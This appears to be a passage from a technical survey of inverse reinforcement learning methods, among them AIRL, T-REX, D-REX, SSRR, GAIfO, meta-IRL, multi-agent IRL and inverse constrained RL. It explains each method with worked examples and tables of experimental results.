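Excluding actions from the reward matters just as much. Suppose a left button leads to a room with a prize and a right button to a room with a fine. A reward for being in the prize room and a reward for pressing the left button produce the same behavior. If an electrician swaps the wires, an agent rewarded for pressing the left button will keep pressing it and pay the fine. Fu and colleagues used a similar example to prove that only a reward that depends on the state alone can still produce the right behavior under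 every possible change in the dynamics.

### The moved wall and the disabled ant

Two experiments tested whether the learned reward still worked after such a change. In the first, a point in a maze had to pass to the left of a wall to reach a goal, and the researchers then changed the wall so that the only way around was on the right. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The scores are averages over five runs.

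| | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| New policy trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL's original policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |

With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn around and crawl on its hind legs, but it scored only 41 percent of what the true reward achieved. The comparison with GAIL is somewhat unfair because GAIL's policy was not retrained in the new environment. AIRL with a state-action reward was retrained and also failed, so the difference between the two AIRL rows is better evidence for Fu and colleagues' argument.

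When nothing changed between training and testing, AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well, so recovering a reward didn't make imitation worse. But restricting the reward to depend only on states sometimes did make it worse. On HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with a state-action reward and 892 with a state-only one. Getting a reward that transfers may therefore mean accepting poorer imitation in the original environment.

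### Criticisms and later variants

The theorem's assumptions rarely hold exactly. Real outcomes are partly random, and people often care about the action itself, for example how much effort it takes. The designer can sometimes make the reward state-only by redefining the state, for example by treating "driving on the hilly road" as a state. This is harder when the effort depends on the force of each movement. The demonstrator must also act with some randomness, according to *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, in the documentation of the software library imitation. Otherwise f would have to match the logarithm of zero.

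Training is also unstable. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, attribute this to brittle approximations and high sensitivity to settings. The reward and the policy are each updated in response to the other, and the final reward may explain behavior only near the final policy. Fu and colleagues noticed that the reward could stop penalizing the mistakes of earlier policies, so a new learner starting from scratch might repeat them. They reduced the problem by also training the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds.

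Later papers found that transfer was still unreliable. *BC-IRL* (2023) reports that earlier IRL methods overfit to the demonstrations instead of learning rewards that generalize, for instance to new starting points and goals. *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (2025) also says that rewards from adversarial methods may not transfer to other environments. The maze and ant results are therefore evidence only that transfer is possible.

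Researchers tried several ways to make the learned reward depend less on the environment's dynamics. *oIRL* (2020) extended AIRL to "options", reusable pieces of behavior that last several steps, and reported good results on complex transfer tasks. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) let the reward depend on actions but tied the shaping function to empowerment, a measure of how much an agent can influence its future states. This constraint also regularizes the policy updates and leaves less freedom to move reward into the shaping terms. But by the algebra of Fu and colleagues' proof, the remaining reward is correct only if the shaping function matches the demonstrator's value function, and states that offer more influence aren't always more valuable.

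Another line of work compares only the states that the learner and the demonstrator visit. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) argues that adversarial methods differ from behavioral cloning mainly because they match the states the demonstrator visits as well as the actions. It proposes f-MAX, which can work from states alone. However, matching states doesn't always determine the behavior. For example, a person walking clockwise around a circular track visits every point as often as one walking counterclockwise.

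*f-IRL* (2020) uses the same comparison to train an explicit reward function that depends only on the state. It adjusts the reward to reduce the divergence between the demonstrator's and the learner's distributions of visited states. Chen and colleagues show that when this is the commonly used KL divergence from the demonstrator's states to the learner's, reducing it is equivalent to maximizing the likelihood of the demonstrations. The gradient then has the same form as the one Wulfmeier and colleagues backpropagated, the demonstrator's visits minus the learner's, but f-IRL does not require planning on a grid. f-IRL, IQ-Learn and Chen and colleagues' own method, PIRO, are all non-adversarial methods designed to train more stably.

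## From 2016: learning from flawed, ranked and video-only demonstrations

In Ho and Ermon's tests, the demonstrators were good at their tasks and the recordings included every motor command. Real data often has neither property. Someone steering a robot arm with a joystick for the first time will drop things, and a video of a person cooking contains no motor commands.

Syed and Schapire's game-theoretic method could improve on a bad driver, but only because the designer specified in advance which features were good. Later methods try to infer this from the data by comparing worse behavior with better behavior.

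### Failures and rankings

Kyriacos Shiarlis and colleagues (2016) gave the learner failed attempts as well as successful ones. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* describes their method, which extends maximum causal entropy IRL. The learned policy must still match the feature expectations of the successes, but the objective also rewards it for differing from those of the failures. For example, if a robot crosses a crowded room and the failed runs differ from the successful ones only in passing closer to people, the failures show that distance matters, which the successes alone might not. The algorithm first focuses on weights that explain the successes and takes the failures into account later, because a failed attempt usually gets most of the task right.

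The method needs a label for every attempt and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. *Learning from Failures* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models, where the "failures" are comparisons that are ambiguous to a reward model or that it gets wrong.

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, did without successes altogether. Their method, T-REX, needs only a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best, and all of them may be bad. Let R(y) be the total learned reward along trajectory y. For each pair, T-REX minimizes

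−log [ exp R(better) / ( exp R(better) + exp R(worse) ) ].

The bracketed term is the softmax probability of choosing the better of two whole trajectories. If the network gives the better one a total reward of 3 and the worse one a total of 2, this probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the totals are reversed, the loss is 1.31. Learning the reward becomes ordinary classification, which needs neither an inner loop nor the demonstrator's actions. Developers use the same loss to train language models from human comparisons.

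Suppose ten people compare a trip on route A with a trip on route B, and eight prefer B. The total loss is smallest when h − 2 = log 4, so h is again 3.39. If all ten prefer B, h again grows without limit.

### Short clips and Atari scores

Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, too few to train a network on images, so T-REX compares short clips. For most Atari games, Brown and colleagues cut 6,000 pairs of clips, each 50 to 100 observations long, and labeled each pair according to the ranking of the full games. Some labels are wrong because a good game can contain a bad stretch. To reduce these errors, they never started the clip from the better game earlier than the clip from the worse one. This also favors rewards that rise as a game progresses. They hid the score and the number of lives so that the network couldn't read them.

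The demonstrations came from partly trained reinforcement learning agents. A new agent then trained on the learned reward for 50 million frames. The table gives the best of three training runs, averaged over 30 games.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |
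| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. The Q*bert score is less impressive than it looks. The agent found a repeatable trick that happened to earn points, luring an enemy off the edge of the board. This trick appears in none of the demonstrations, and the learned reward predicted true scores poorly in that game.

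On simulated bodies, the researchers measured distance traveled and gave T-REX two or three sets of demonstrations of increasing quality.

| Body (distance when trained on the true reward) | Best demonstration in each set | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (199.1) | 12.5, 45.0, 89.9 | 46.9, 61.6, 143.4 |
| Hopper (15.9) | 3.7, 5.4, 8.0 | 15.1, 10.1, 15.8 |
| Ant (182.2) | 1.6, 54.6 | 4.9, 7.3 |

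The worst HalfCheetah demonstrations show a body crawling, and T-REX learned from them to crawl faster but not to run. On Ant, better demonstrations barely helped, and the learner performed far worse than the best demonstration.

T-REX tolerated ranking errors in up to about 15 percent of pairs on Hopper. When paid online workers ranked demonstrations for eight Atari games, their majority votes were right for 59 to 88 percent of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five games. It also worked on HalfCheetah and Hopper when an agent's attempts were ranked in the order it made them, on the assumption that it improved with practice. When T-REX learned from human novices, it beat the best player at three games but scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge and lost at Ms. Pac-Man. Both of these games, like Hero, require finding a way through a maze while balancing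 several aims.

### Making worse demonstrations on purpose

D-REX, from Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removes the need for someone to rank anything:

1. Train a behavioral clone on the unranked demonstrations.
2. Run the clone with noise, replacing its action with a random one some fraction of the time.
3. Repeat at several noise levels, and rank the resulting trajectories from most to least noisy.
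4. Train a reward on this ranking with T-REX, then a policy on the reward.

If collisions become more common as the noise increases, they are probably bad, while a feature that is equally common at every noise level can be left out of the reward. D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks, scoring 973 against 188 on HalfCheetah and 7,220 against 2,216 in Beam Rider. The gain was much smaller in Seaquest (801 against 720), and D-REX did much worse than the best demonstration in Pong (−9.5 against 14).

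Ranking by noise uses only the order of the noise levels and ignores the size of the gaps between them. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) showed the effect with one trajectory at each of three noise levels. If the total predicted rewards of the best and worst trajectories are held fixed, the loss is smallest when the middle total is exactly halfway between them. D-REX therefore treats noise levels of 0, 1 and 100 percent the same as 0, 50 and 100 percent, although one percent noise probably does little harm.

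Their method, SSRR, estimates how quickly performance falls as noise is added. It runs AIRL on the flawed demonstrations to get a rough reward and policy, adds noise to the policy, and scores the resulting trajectories with the rough reward. It then fits an S-shaped curve to those scores and trains a new reward network to reproduce the curve's value for each trajectory. In ten simulated environments, S-shaped curves fitted the true relationship between noise and performance almost perfectly. Chen and colleagues also added noise while training AIRL, so that the rough reward would be reliable over a wider range of states.

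| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

Part of this improvement comes from the data rather than the curve. On Hopper, D-REX's learned reward had no correlation with the true reward when D-REX used trajectories from a behavioral clone, but a correlation of 0.88 when it used trajectories from noisy AIRL. SSRR reached 0.94 with the same noisy AIRL trajectories. For both methods, the researchers picked the best of five learned rewards by comparing them with the true reward, which is impossible on a real task, where the true reward is unknown.

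Using SSRR, a physical robot arm learned from five mediocre table tennis strokes by a person and succeeded 75 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for AIRL alone. Counting only successful strokes, it returned the ball 32 percent faster than the person had.

In *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021), the same group described two weaknesses of noise: the harm depends on whether the noise hits a critical moment, and random errors cover only some of the ways to do a task badly. For example, noise is unlikely to reproduce the mistake of a beginner who always grips a cup too low.

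### When is it safe to go beyond the demonstrator?

The D-REX paper proves a sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator on average:

demonstrator's shortfall > planning error + 2ε / (1 − γ).

Here ε is the largest error in the learned reward in any state, and the planning error is the largest gap between the feature expectations of the learned policy and those of the truly optimal one. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible total is 100. If ε is 0.01, the demonstrator must fall short of the optimal policy's total by more than 2 plus the planning error. If ε is 0.1, the shortfall must exceed 20 plus the planning error. The learned policy can therefore beat a bad demonstrator more easily than a good one.

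The phrase "in any state" is a problem because a policy trained on the learned reward will go wherever that reward is high, including states that no demonstration visited. A ranking of the demonstrations gives little information about the error in those states.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this directly. They added varying amounts of noise to a skilled policy, as D-REX does with a cloned policy, and used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs of trajectories without error. They trained a reward network on these pairs, checked it on new pairs, and then trained a policy on the learned reward.

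| Simulated task | New pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reaching arm folded up and spun. Joint speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, so by spinning far faster than in any example, the arm earned a total learned reward of 45, compared with 3.4 for a policy that reached the target. In the feeding task, nearly every training trajectory approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

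Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint velocities greatly helped the reaching arm. It couldn't fix the feeding task, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position, which the reward needs. Errors in the labels made the policies worse even though accuracy on new pairs stayed high. A penalty for leaving the training data also made results worse.

T-REX's scores remain valid, but these results show that ranking accuracy on similar data is poor evidence that a reward is safe to optimize. Tien and colleagues suggest collecting new comparisons as the policy changes, so that someone sees the spinning arm and ranks it last. T-REX and D-REX instead finalize the reward before training the policy, a weakness that *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) also criticizes.

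### Demonstrators with different weaknesses

Sometimes demonstrators can't be ranked, as when two cooks are equally good overall but one is better at sauces and the other at pastry. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, from May 2026, requires only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal behavior. Each limit rules out some reward functions, and the method keeps the rest.

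The two routes show how this narrows the answer. As before, a limit of 0.2 minutes per trip for the driver puts h between 1.75 and 3. Suppose a second driver with the same preferences takes A on eight trips out of ten. Under the same limit, that driver's choices put h between 1 and 2.25. Together, the two drivers' choices put h between 1.75 and 2.25.

The paper proves that such an intersection can recover the right rewards even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided their behavior covers enough of the problem. In one experiment, 20 demonstrators crossed a grid with 20 portals, and each knew how to use only one. The truly optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward dropped from 0.39 with one demonstrator to 0.04 with all 20. With maximum entropy IRL, the shortfall hardly changed, from 0.56 to 0.55, because that method gives high reward to whatever the demonstrators do often,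 including their shared mistakes.

Limits that are too strict can exclude the true reward, and limits that are too loose exclude almost nothing. The paper suggests starting with loose limits and tightening them while watching performance on validation data.

### When the actions are missing

A video doesn't show which commands produced the behavior. Comparing only the visited states isn't always enough, as the circular track example shows. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) solved this by comparing transitions. Its method, GAIfO, uses the same adversarial training as GAIL, but the discriminator receives a state and the next state, D(s,s'), instead of a state and an action. Two actions with the same effect then count as the same behavior, which is reasonable when only the effect matters.

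On four simulated control tasks, GAIfO performed about as well as GAIL, which had access to the demonstrator's actions. It usually did much better than two other methods that work without them. One infers the missing actions from a learned model of the dynamics and then trains a policy to copy them, so its errors build up. The other rewards the learner for resembling the demonstration at the same moment, which works badly for hopping and walking because it penalizes harmless timing differences, such as being half a step out of phase.

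GAIfO also learned from rendered images. It performed worse than the demonstrator, which had trained on exact positions and velocities, but matched an agent that learned from images with the true reward. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey, lists GAIfO's need for fresh samples from the current policy as a main limitation. Some successors give a separate reward for each patch of the image, which gives more detailed guidance than one number per frame.

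### Other cameras and other bodies

GAIfO's demonstrator and learner looked alike and appeared from the same angle. If the angle differs, a discriminator can identify the learner from the background alone, whatever the learner does. In *Third-Person Imitation Learning*, Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017) trained three networks to prevent this. The first turns an image into features. The second uses the features of two images, four steps apart, to classify the behavior as skilled or unskilled. The third uses the features of one image to predict which environment it came from.

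The second and third networks are both trained to be accurate. But when the third network's error signal reaches the feature network, the algorithm reverses its sign, so the features change in whatever way makes the environment harder to predict. This is called domain confusion. The data must include unskilled behavior filmed in the demonstrator's environment. Otherwise the skill and environment labels would always coincide, and removing information about the environment from the features would also remove information about skill.

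The method learned reasonable policies on three simple simulated tasks, two of them with cameras about 40 degrees apart. In the third, balancing a pendulum, the researchers changed only the pendulum's color, because changing the camera left the features with too little information. Performance was much worse without domain confusion. Imitation from the learner's own viewpoint still worked better than the method, and on the simplest task the reward fell roughly in proportion to the difference in camera angle.

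A different body is harder to handle, since a person and a robot may do the same job at different speeds and with different movements. Zakka and colleagues, in *XIRL* (2021), use a technique called temporal cycle-consistency to line up videos by progress through the task, without anyone having to label the bodies or the stages. For example, the method starts from frame 30 of one video, finds the most similar frame in a second video, then finds the frame in the first video most similar to that one. Training adjusts the embedding, the list of numbers that represents each frame, until such round trips end close to where they started. Frames with the same embedding should then show the same stage of the task, whoever is performing it.

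XIRL averages the embeddings of the videos' final frames to get a goal embedding. The reward for any new image is minus the distance from its embedding to the goal, so a robot earns more as it gets closer to finishing the task. In simulation, robots with body types absent from the videos learned significantly better with this reward than with other learned rewards. Robots with body types shown in the videos also needed less practice with it than with the other rewards.

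XIRL assumes that every video shows the task done properly, so flawed demonstrations are again a problem. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) uses human feedback to shape the embedding when some videos end in failure.

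## Several tasks, several agents, constraints and tasks with memory

Most of the methods so far assume that the demonstrator acts alone and has one reward, which depends only on the current state and action. These assumptions often fail in real recordings. A family may share the car, traffic depends on what other drivers do, some roads may be forbidden rather than just unpleasant, and an errand may count as done only if its steps happen in the right order.

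### Sorting demonstrations by intention

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, give the example of a driver who heads safely to the store one day and rushes to a meeting the next. Nobody has labeled the recordings, so the learner has to sort them and infer the rewards at the same time. The method uses expectation-maximization (EM), a standard technique for fitting a model when labels are missing:

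1. Choose a number of clusters K, and give each cluster random reward weights and a random share of the data.
2. For each trajectory, compute the probability that it belongs to each cluster. This is proportional to the cluster's share times the probability of the trajectory's actions under that cluster's softmax policy.
3. Set each cluster's share to its average probability in step 2. Then run IRL once per cluster on all the trajectories, weighting each trajectory by its probability of belonging there.
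4. Return to step 2 until a set number of rounds is complete.

Given a trajectory from a new demonstrator, the learner uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability that the trajectory belongs to each cluster. It then plans with the average of the clusters' rewards, weighted by those probabilities.

In one test, two simulated people crossed a 5 by 5 grid with puddles, which one avoided and the other ignored. With 12 trajectories and K = 5, EM found two distinct policies plus three duplicates, and it split the ambiguous trajectories between clusters. In a driving simulator, a person imitated four styles, including avoiding collisions without caring about staying on the road. When the task was to reproduce that style from a new recording, EM used the data much better than learning from the new recording alone or pooling all the recordings as if they came from one driver.

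To separate two people, the observer needs several choices by the same person, as the example of the driver with two routes shows. Suppose two people may share the car and each of the ten trips is a separate trajectory. With τ = 1, equal shares and starting guesses of h = 5 and h = 1, a trip on route B has a 78 percent probability of belonging to the first person, and a trip on A has 6 percent. The next step changes the estimates to 5.9 and 1.9, and EM then stops because this mixture already predicts B on 80 percent of trips. Other starting guesses would lead to other pairs, and a single driver with h = 3.39 fits just as well. If one person made all five trips in a week, all on B, the probability that it was the first person would be 99.8 percent under the original starting guesses.

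Later methods infer the number of clusters from the data. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a prior called the Chinese restaurant process. Under this prior, a trajectory joins an existing cluster with probability proportional to the number of trajectories already in it, or starts a new cluster with probability proportional to a constant. If two clusters have 5 and 7 trajectories and the constant is 1, the next trajectory starts a new cluster with prior probability 1/13. One neural network computes features for all the clusters, and a smaller network for each cluster turns those features into a reward.

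People's intentions can also change partway through a recording. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) treats the current intention as a hidden state that switches at random, and uses EM to estimate the switching probabilities along with the rewards. According to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), most methods for multiple intentions still handle only discrete states. For example, one application that grouped students by learning behavior used 17 discrete features.

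### Sharing information through a prior

Clustering treats everyone in a cluster as identical. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) instead gives each task its own reward and assumes that all the rewards come from a common distribution. That distribution is also unknown, so it has a prior too, and the demonstrations update the estimates of both the rewards and the distribution.

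Suppose a new driver has made only two trips, both on route A. These trips alone would push the estimate of h down without limit. If data from many other drivers show that h is roughly normally distributed with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 0.5, the most probable value for the new driver is about 3.0. More trips would gradually outweigh the information from the other drivers.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf consider softmax choice hard to justify, so their second model puts a prior directly on how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal. It samples policies that fit the recorded actions, computes each policy's worst shortfall under every candidate reward, and favors rewards under which the shortfall is small. For a finite list of rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the expected error in the value function from using K sampled policies is at most

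(2 + ½√(ln K)) / ((1 − γ)√K).

With γ = 0.95 and 10,000 samples, the bound is 0.7 out of a possible total of 20. It covers only sampling error, not mistakes in the prior.

In experiments on random MDPs, the learner received one 50-step demonstration per task. As the number of tasks grew, the hierarchical method produced better policies because it learned more about the common distribution, while a method that assumed a single reward for all tasks slowly got worse.

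### A reward from one or a few demonstrations

A neural network that maps images to rewards has far too many weights to learn from five demonstrations. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use earlier tasks to find good starting weights θ. Their method, MandRIL, works as follows:

1. Pick some training tasks and split each one's demonstrations into two sets.
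2. For each task, take a maximum entropy gradient step on the first set, starting from θ. This gives new weights φ = θ − α∇L₁(θ), where L₁ is minus the log likelihood of that set.
3. Compute the loss L₂(φ) on the second set.
4. Change θ in the direction that reduces the sum of these second losses, and return to step 1.

The starting weights need to be easy to adapt, but they don't have to be good for any particular task. Step 4 is difficult because L₂ depends on θ through the update in step 2. The algorithm must therefore use the known dynamics to compute how the expected state visits would change if the reward changed.

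Xu and colleagues tested MandRIL in simulated houses, where an agent had to reach an object or room, or fetch an object and carry it somewhere. The reward network received first-person images with every object labeled. The table gives success rates on new tasks with five demonstrations each.

| Method | Carrying, familiar houses | Navigation, familiar houses | Carrying, new houses | Navigation, new houses |
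|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 0.4% | 8.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |
| Maximum entropy, from scratch | 42.4% | 87.9% | 48.1% | 89.9% |
| Maximum entropy, pretrained on all tasks | 37.3% | 83.7% | 38.3% | 89.7% |
| MandRIL | 52.3% | 90.7% | 56.3% | 91.0% |

The gain is clear for carrying and small for navigation. The paper also reports an overall rate of 77.3 percent in familiar houses, but the mix of tasks implied by the other rows would give about 72 percent. Ordinary pretraining made results worse than starting from scratch, so the improvement comes from optimizing θ for adaptation, not just from seeing more data. In a second test, on navigation in small maps, learning from scratch caught up once it had 20 demonstrations.

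*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) removed the need for known dynamics and for demonstrations grouped by task. Its method, PEMIRL, adds a context variable m to adversarial IRL. One network maps a demonstration to m, which might come to represent a goal's position. The reward f(s,a,m) and the policy both take m as input, so a single demonstration of a new task is enough to select a reward.

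Ordinary adversarial training can learn a reward that ignores m and averages over all the tasks. PEMIRL therefore adds a term that is high when the first network can recover m from the behavior that f(s,a,m) produces.

Yu and colleagues repeated the moved-wall and disabled-ant tests from the adversarial IRL paper with tasks that differed in the goal's position or the ant's direction. They gave each method one demonstration of a new task, then changed the dynamics and trained a new policy on the learned reward.

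| Source of the reward | Moved wall | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's score | −5.4 | 331.2 |
| PEMIRL | −9.0 | 152.6 |
| Discriminator of an imitation method with context | −29.7 | −38.7 |
| Adversarial IRL without context | −29.1 | −76.2 |

PEMIRL's reward still worked after the dynamics changed, although the ant reached only 46 percent of the expert's score. When the dynamics stayed the same, PEMIRL and the imitation method performed about equally well, as adversarial IRL and GAIL had on single tasks.

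Both methods need a large collection of tasks before training starts. A household robot would instead learn one chore after another. Mendez, Shivkumar and Eaton (2018), in *Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward weights for task t as

θ⁽ᵗ⁾ = L s⁽ᵗ⁾.

The columns of L are reward components that all the tasks share, such as a penalty for breaking dishes, and s⁽ᵗ⁾ specifies how much of each component task t uses. For a new task, the algorithm first runs ordinary maximum entropy IRL. It then looks for a combination of a few existing components that approximates the resulting weights, tolerating larger errors in weights that the demonstrations barely determine. Finally, it adjusts L.

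The computation needed to add a task doesn't depend on how many came before, and improving L can also improve the rewards for earlier tasks without new demonstrations. Mendez and colleagues report that the method significantly outperformed maximum entropy IRL trained separately on each task, and matched or beat Gaussian process IRL with much less computation.

### One reward, several environments

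All these methods use several tasks to learn several rewards. Recording one task in several environments, by contrast, makes a single reward less ambiguous. In the earlier bridge example, ordinary traffic couldn't reveal the error in the inferred reward. Also watching drivers while the bridge is closed reveals it immediately, because a driver with that reward would keep circling and real drivers don't.

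A second environment helps only if it provides information that the first does not. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) measure how much environments differ using principal angles, which generalize the angle between two lines to higher-dimensional spaces. Their result also covers rewards learned from recorded demonstrations, whereas Cao and colleagues' earlier result about two environments assumed that the observer knows the demonstrator's whole policy.

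In November 2026, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a method for choosing where to record. It suits cases in which changing the environment is cheap and demonstrations are expensive, as in a robotics lab that can easily change the weight or friction of objects. The method has two phases:

1. Record demonstrations in each available environment in turn until there is enough data for a rough estimate of the reward weights.
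2. For each environment, calculate how strongly the demonstrator's behavior there would respond to changes in the weights that are still poorly known. Record the next demonstration where the response is largest, update the estimate, and repeat.

After the first phase, the upper bound on the loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, regardless of how many environments are available. For an environment outside the set, the bound also includes error from any part of the reward that affects behavior there but cannot be inferred from the recorded environments.

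The researchers tested the method on 100 random mazes with the same three goals. A version that skipped the first phase was as accurate after 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes was after 100. The full method needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up with that version, so the phase the proof relies on slowed learning in practice. The method often chose mazes in which every goal was blocked. A demonstrator who can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that the remaining squares are all worth the same.

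In a separate test on random MDPs, the worst loss over 1,000 new environments was 0.13 without the first phase, 0.14 with it, 0.20 for cycling and 0.24 for IRL in a single environment. These tests used small environments with known dynamics and noise scale. Villin and colleagues leave neural network rewards to future work.

### From optimality to equilibrium

When several people's choices affect one another, each person's best choice depends on what the others do. IRL then needs a different assumption about behavior, usually equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own action.

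Suppose two neighbors leave for work at the same time. Road A takes 10 minutes and road B takes 12, and each minute of travel reduces a neighbor's reward by 1. If both take A, they get in each other's way, which reduces each one's reward by a further c. The observer wants to know c. The table gives the first neighbor's reward, then the second's.

| | Second takes A | Second takes B |
|---|---|---|
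| First takes A | −10 − c, −10 − c | −10, −12 |
| First takes B | −12, −10 | −12, −12 |

If c is above 2, the game has three Nash equilibria, in which the neighbors choose independently. The first can take A while the second takes B, the second can take A while the first takes B, or each can take A with probability 2/c. So even an observer who knows c can't predict who will take A. This ambiguity adds to the usual one about rewards.

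Suppose the observer watches for ten days. Both neighbors take A on one day and B on another, and they split up on the other eight, with each taking A on four of those days. Each neighbor thus takes A half the time. If they choose independently, they must be indifferent between the roads, so 2/c = 0.5 and c = 4. But independent choices would put both on A on 2.5 days out of ten on average. It may have happened only once by luck, or the neighbors may be coordinating whose turn it is to take A.

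A correlated equilibrium allows for such coordination. It only requires that no player would do better by switching actions, given how the others usually behave when that player takes the current action. The first neighbor took A on five days and earned −50 − c in total, while B would have earned −60, so c is at most 10. The same neighbor took B on five other days and earned −60 in total, while A would have earned −50 − 4c, so c is at least 2.5. The second neighbor's choices give the same limits.

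The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, like Ng and Russell's for a single agent. Volodymyr Kuleshov and Okke Schrijvers (2015) studied them in games too large to write out as a table. With 30 drivers and two roads, there are more than a billion possible outcomes, but a few numbers may describe how each road slows down as it fills. They proved that, for many such games, a polynomial-time algorithm can find rewards consistent with a given correlated equilibrium. If the observer must also infer the game's structure, such as which players affect one another, the problem is NP-hard in general.

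Real players may not be in exact equilibrium. Kevin Waugh, Brian Ziebart and Drew Bagnell (2011) therefore compare regret, the amount a player could have gained by switching actions according to some rule. They call a distribution over outcomes an inverse correlated equilibrium if, for any reward weights, the players have no more to gain from switching than the observed players had. Many distributions usually qualify, and the method picks the one with the highest entropy. Like Abbeel and Ng's approach, it gives a guarantee for every possible reward without having to identify the true one.

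In multi-agent adversarial IRL (2019), Lantao Yu, Jiaming Song and Stefano Ermon used softmax choice to handle both mistakes and multiple equilibria. In their model, the players take turns revising their actions, each making a softmax choice given what the others are currently doing. In a one-shot game like the neighbors', this process has a unique long-run distribution, so the observer doesn't have to guess which equilibrium the players chose.

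Computing that distribution is difficult in a large game, so the method instead fits the probability of each player's action given the others' actions, known as the pseudolikelihood. When one neighbor took A, the other took B four times out of five. With τ = 1, the log odds of B in that situation are c − 2, so c = 2 + log 4 ≈ 3.39. From the same ten days, the observer could therefore estimate c as 4, 3.39, or anything from 2.5 to 10, depending on how they believe the neighbors choose.

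For larger problems, the algorithm runs adversarial IRL with a separate policy and discriminator for each agent, and trains them all while the agents act together. In simulated cooperative and competitive games, the learned rewards correlated strongly with the true ones, and the policies imitated the demonstrators better than those from earlier methods. However, potential shaping can affect each agent's reward separately.

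The ambiguity between equilibria matters less in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, because each player's expected reward is the same in every Nash equilibrium. Arora and Doshi mention a Bayesian method for such games.

### Inferring what is forbidden

A delivery robot's designer may know the goal exactly, such as arriving quickly, but not all the places the robot must avoid. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning takes the reward as known and infers the constraints from demonstrations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines the demonstrator's problem as maximizing expected reward while keeping expected total cost below a limit ε. A hard constraint sets ε to the lowest possible cost, usually zero, and a soft constraint allows some cost.

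Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry (2020) treat hard constraints with the maximum entropy model. Let C be a set of forbidden states. The probability of a trajectory y is

P(y | C) = exp(r(y)) / Z(C) if y avoids C, and 0 otherwise,

where Z(C) adds up exp(r(y)) over all the trajectories that avoid C. The reward is known, so the numerators for the demonstrations are fixed. Forbidding more states can therefore raise the likelihood only by making Z(C) smaller. The best states to forbid are those that trajectories with high rewards often pass through but that no demonstration ever visits.

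The greedy algorithm finds them one at a time:

1. Compute the distribution over trajectories under the current constraints.
2. For each state that no demonstration visits, add up the probability of the trajectories that pass through it.
3. Forbid the state with the largest total.
4. Stop when the next state would add too little, and otherwise return to step 1.

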